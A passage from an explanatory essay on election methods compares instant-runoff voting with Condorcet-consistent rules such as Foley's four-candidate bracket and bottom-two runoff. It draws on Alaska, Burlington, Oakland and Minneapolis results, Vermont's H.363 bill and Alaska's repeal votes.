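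The fallback would also have rewarded burying in Alaska's August 2022 election. If enough Peltola voters had insincerely ranked Begich last to create a cycle, the fallback would have compared Peltola and Palin, the two candidates with the most first places, and Peltola would have won.

Representatives Robert Hooper of Burlington and Kate Nugent of South Burlington sponsored the bill, H.363. The Vermont Legislature's record of it ends with its referral to a House committee on 26 February 2025 and lists no witnesses. An earlier version, H.424, got as far as testimony from Hooper and a Burlington resident, Robert Bristow-Johnson. In February 2025, legislators were also considering a separate bill to use IRV in presidential primaries, which Devlin (2025) summarised for them in *Bill Overview*.

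### Bracket Voting

Foley's latest proposal, published in the Ohio State Law Journal in 2025, has no fallback or tie-break. Four finalists enter a bracket, as in a sports tournament. The first seed meets the fourth, the second meets the third, and the winners meet in the final. Foley would normally seed the candidates by their votes in a preliminary round, but he also allows other criteria or a random draw.

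Voters could rank all four candidates on one November ballot, and a computer would work out the semifinals and the final. Or they could choose one candidate from each semifinal pair in September and vote in the final in November.

To avoid a third round of voting, Foley suggests dropping the state-run primary. Candidates could collect signatures, on paper or online, and the four with the most would qualify. Voters could sign any number of petitions, so this would amount to approval voting. In another version, the four parties with the most registered voters would each nominate one candidate by whatever method they chose.

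Foley also mentions a single ballot without rankings that mirrors the bracket. Any of four pairings could turn out to be the final, so a voter who wanted a say in every case would have to answer two semifinal questions and four about the final, the same six comparisons as in a full round robin. Holding two separate votes avoids this complexity but requires an extra trip to the polls. It also weakens the guarantee that a Condorcet winner will win, because, as Foley notes, that guarantee assumes the same turnout and preferences in both rounds.

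Foley's argument for the bracket begins with elections that have no Condorcet winner. A majority would have preferred someone else to whoever wins, so he sees no outside standard for calling the result right or wrong. The result can also depend on the primary rule. If twelve candidates enter, one reasonable rule might send A, B, C and D to the final round and another might send A, B, E and F, and the same voters might then elect A in the first case and B in the second. Foley concludes that a constitution must simply choose a path, and that the winner is legitimate because she won on that path.

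To decide which path is fair, he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls and imagines himself as a lawyer negotiating a constitution for a client whose identity he doesn't know. The client might find complicated rules a barrier to voting, so the lawyer would want a rule that nearly everyone already understands. Americans filled in 39 million brackets for the 2025 college basketball tournaments.

### When the seeding picks the winner

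A four-candidate bracket always elects a Copeland winner, which limits the harm a bad seeding can do. But if several candidates tie as Copeland winners, the seeding may decide which of them is elected. In Foley's five-candidate example, removing the Conservative leaves first places split 34% for the Populist, 25% for the Progressive, 22% for the Opportunist and 19% for the Liberal. The Liberal then beats the Populist 51 to 49, the Opportunist beats the Progressive, and the Opportunist beats the Liberal 56 to 44 in the final.

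Suppose 2% of voters switch from the Opportunist to the Liberal in the preliminary round, but all head-to-head preferences stay the same. The Liberal moves up to third seed and the Opportunist drops to fourth. The Populist beats the Opportunist by 52 to 48, the Liberal beats the Progressive by 75 to 25, and the Liberal beats the Populist in the final by 51 to 49. The Populist wins neither bracket, despite having the smallest head-to-head loss of the three.

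Foley accepts this openly. He compares it to an upset in sport, where the champion might have lost to a team that someone else knocked out. The comparison is partly fair, since candidates in a cycle have no clear claim over one another. Unlike sports fans, though, voters help decide the seeding through the preliminary round, and parties with good polls would know which pairing they needed and have an incentive to seek it. A random draw would remove that incentive, but chance would then choose among the candidates in the cycle. A tie-break by smallest loss uses the margins, which still carry information about what voters want.

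A bracket can also give voters a reason to vote insincerely when there is a Condorcet winner. If Alaska's August 2022 candidates had been in a bracket with a weak fourth candidate, seeded by first-place votes, Peltola would have faced the weak candidate and Begich would have faced Palin. About 18,800 of the 47,407 Peltola voters who ranked Begich second could have sent Palin to the final by voting for her over Begich, and Peltola would then have beaten Palin.

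Foley names one other procedure, bottom-two runoff, as equally fair. It takes the two candidates with the fewest first-place votes, eliminates the one who loses their pairwise contest, and repeats until one candidate remains. This is sequential pairwise voting with an agenda set by the voters' first choices. The candidate with the most first-place votes usually enters last, which is the best position under sincere voting, and always wins in a cycle of three.

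The two American elections known to have had no Condorcet winner show how much these proposals differ. The table counts only the three leading candidates in each election and assumes that no voter changes their mind before a second vote.

| Rule | Oakland 2022 | Minneapolis 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus Choice Voting | Hutchinson | Arab |
| Round-robin primary and final | Hutchinson | Worlobah |
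| Vermont's H.363 | Hutchinson | Worlobah |
| Bottom-two runoff, or a bracket in which the first seed skips the semifinal | Resnick | Arab |
| IRV | Hutchinson | Worlobah |

### The public case for IRV, and the replies

FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, argues for it first from experience. Its *Ranked choice voting FAQ* lists about 50 American cities, counties and states that use ranked choice voting, along with Australia, Ireland, Northern Ireland and Malta. Of the dozens of American local governments that have adopted it since 1970, four repealed it. Two of those later voted to bring it back, including Burlington, where nearly two-thirds of voters were in favour.

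Instant-runoff voting's record of use is an advantage, even though some of the places listed use the multi-seat version. Election officials know how to print the ballots, count them and defend the result in court. The pairwise rules could use the same ballots and much of the same equipment, but nobody knows how parties and voters would behave under them. The lack of a record is partly circular, since a rule can't build one until someone adopts it. Equal Vote says the pairwise rules haven't been adopted mainly because reformers haven't agreed on one Condorcet-consistent rule and because people have exaggerated worries about tie-breaks.

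FairVote also reports that IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 99.6% of American races from 2004 to 2026. That figure includes races in which a candidate won a majority of first choices, where IRV always elects the Condorcet winner. Excluding those races, IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 181 of 183 races through 2022. FairVote says on the same page that only two American races may have been non-monotonic, but the recounts of Burlington, Minneapolis and Oakland show at least three.

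The strongest argument is that ranking a second candidate under IRV never hurts the first, which no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee. Equal Vote calls it "objectively false" that voters can safely put their honest favourite first under IRV. That is also right, but it concerns a different risk. Some Palin voters in August 2022 would have got a better result by ranking Begich first, although listing him second did Palin no harm. Equal Vote goes too far when it tells voters that "the best strategy is honesty" under Ranked Robin, because burying a rival can get voters a better result under any Condorcet-consistent rule.

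Many of IRV's supporters also think a winner should have substantial first-choice support, so that nobody wins just by being everyone's inoffensive second choice. That concern applies more to a hypothetical candidate with 5% of first choices than to the two Condorcet winners IRV is known to have eliminated. Among the last three candidates, Montroll had 29% of first choices in Burlington and Begich had 28.5% in Alaska.

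The two sides also disagree about how the voting rules affect campaigns. FairVote says that IRV rewards candidates who seek backup support outside their base. Peace argues in *Beyond Ranked Choice Voting* that IRV encourages candidates to consolidate a loyal base, because they must first survive the eliminations, while pairwise counting rewards broad second- and third-choice support. Peace's argument is stronger in theory, because a second choice counts under a pairwise rule even if the voter's favourite is never eliminated. No one has yet been able to test it by observing a campaign for public office under Copeland's method.

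### Alaska's three votes

Alaskans narrowly adopted IRV and a top-four primary in 2020. In 2024 a repeal measure failed by fewer than a thousand votes out of more than 300,000. Voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon rejected proposals to introduce IRV that year. Alaska's second repeal attempt failed by 54% to 46% in November 2026, the widest margin of the three votes according to Huang, writing for FairVote.

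The result is good evidence that Alaskans are content with their system as a whole, but weaker evidence of what they think about the counting rule, because the repeal would also have ended the top-four primary and a requirement to disclose political contributions above $2,000.

The campaign also showed that parties can change how people fill in a ranked ballot. In the governor's race, Republican candidates asked their supporters to rank every Republican, and more than 67% of those who put a Republican first also ranked a second candidate, compared with 25% of supporters of Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, the only Democrat running. A pairwise count depends heavily on lower rankings, so this kind of campaigning could matter more under Copeland's method. The repeal measure did not give Alaskans the option of keeping ranked ballots and counting them by Copeland's method.
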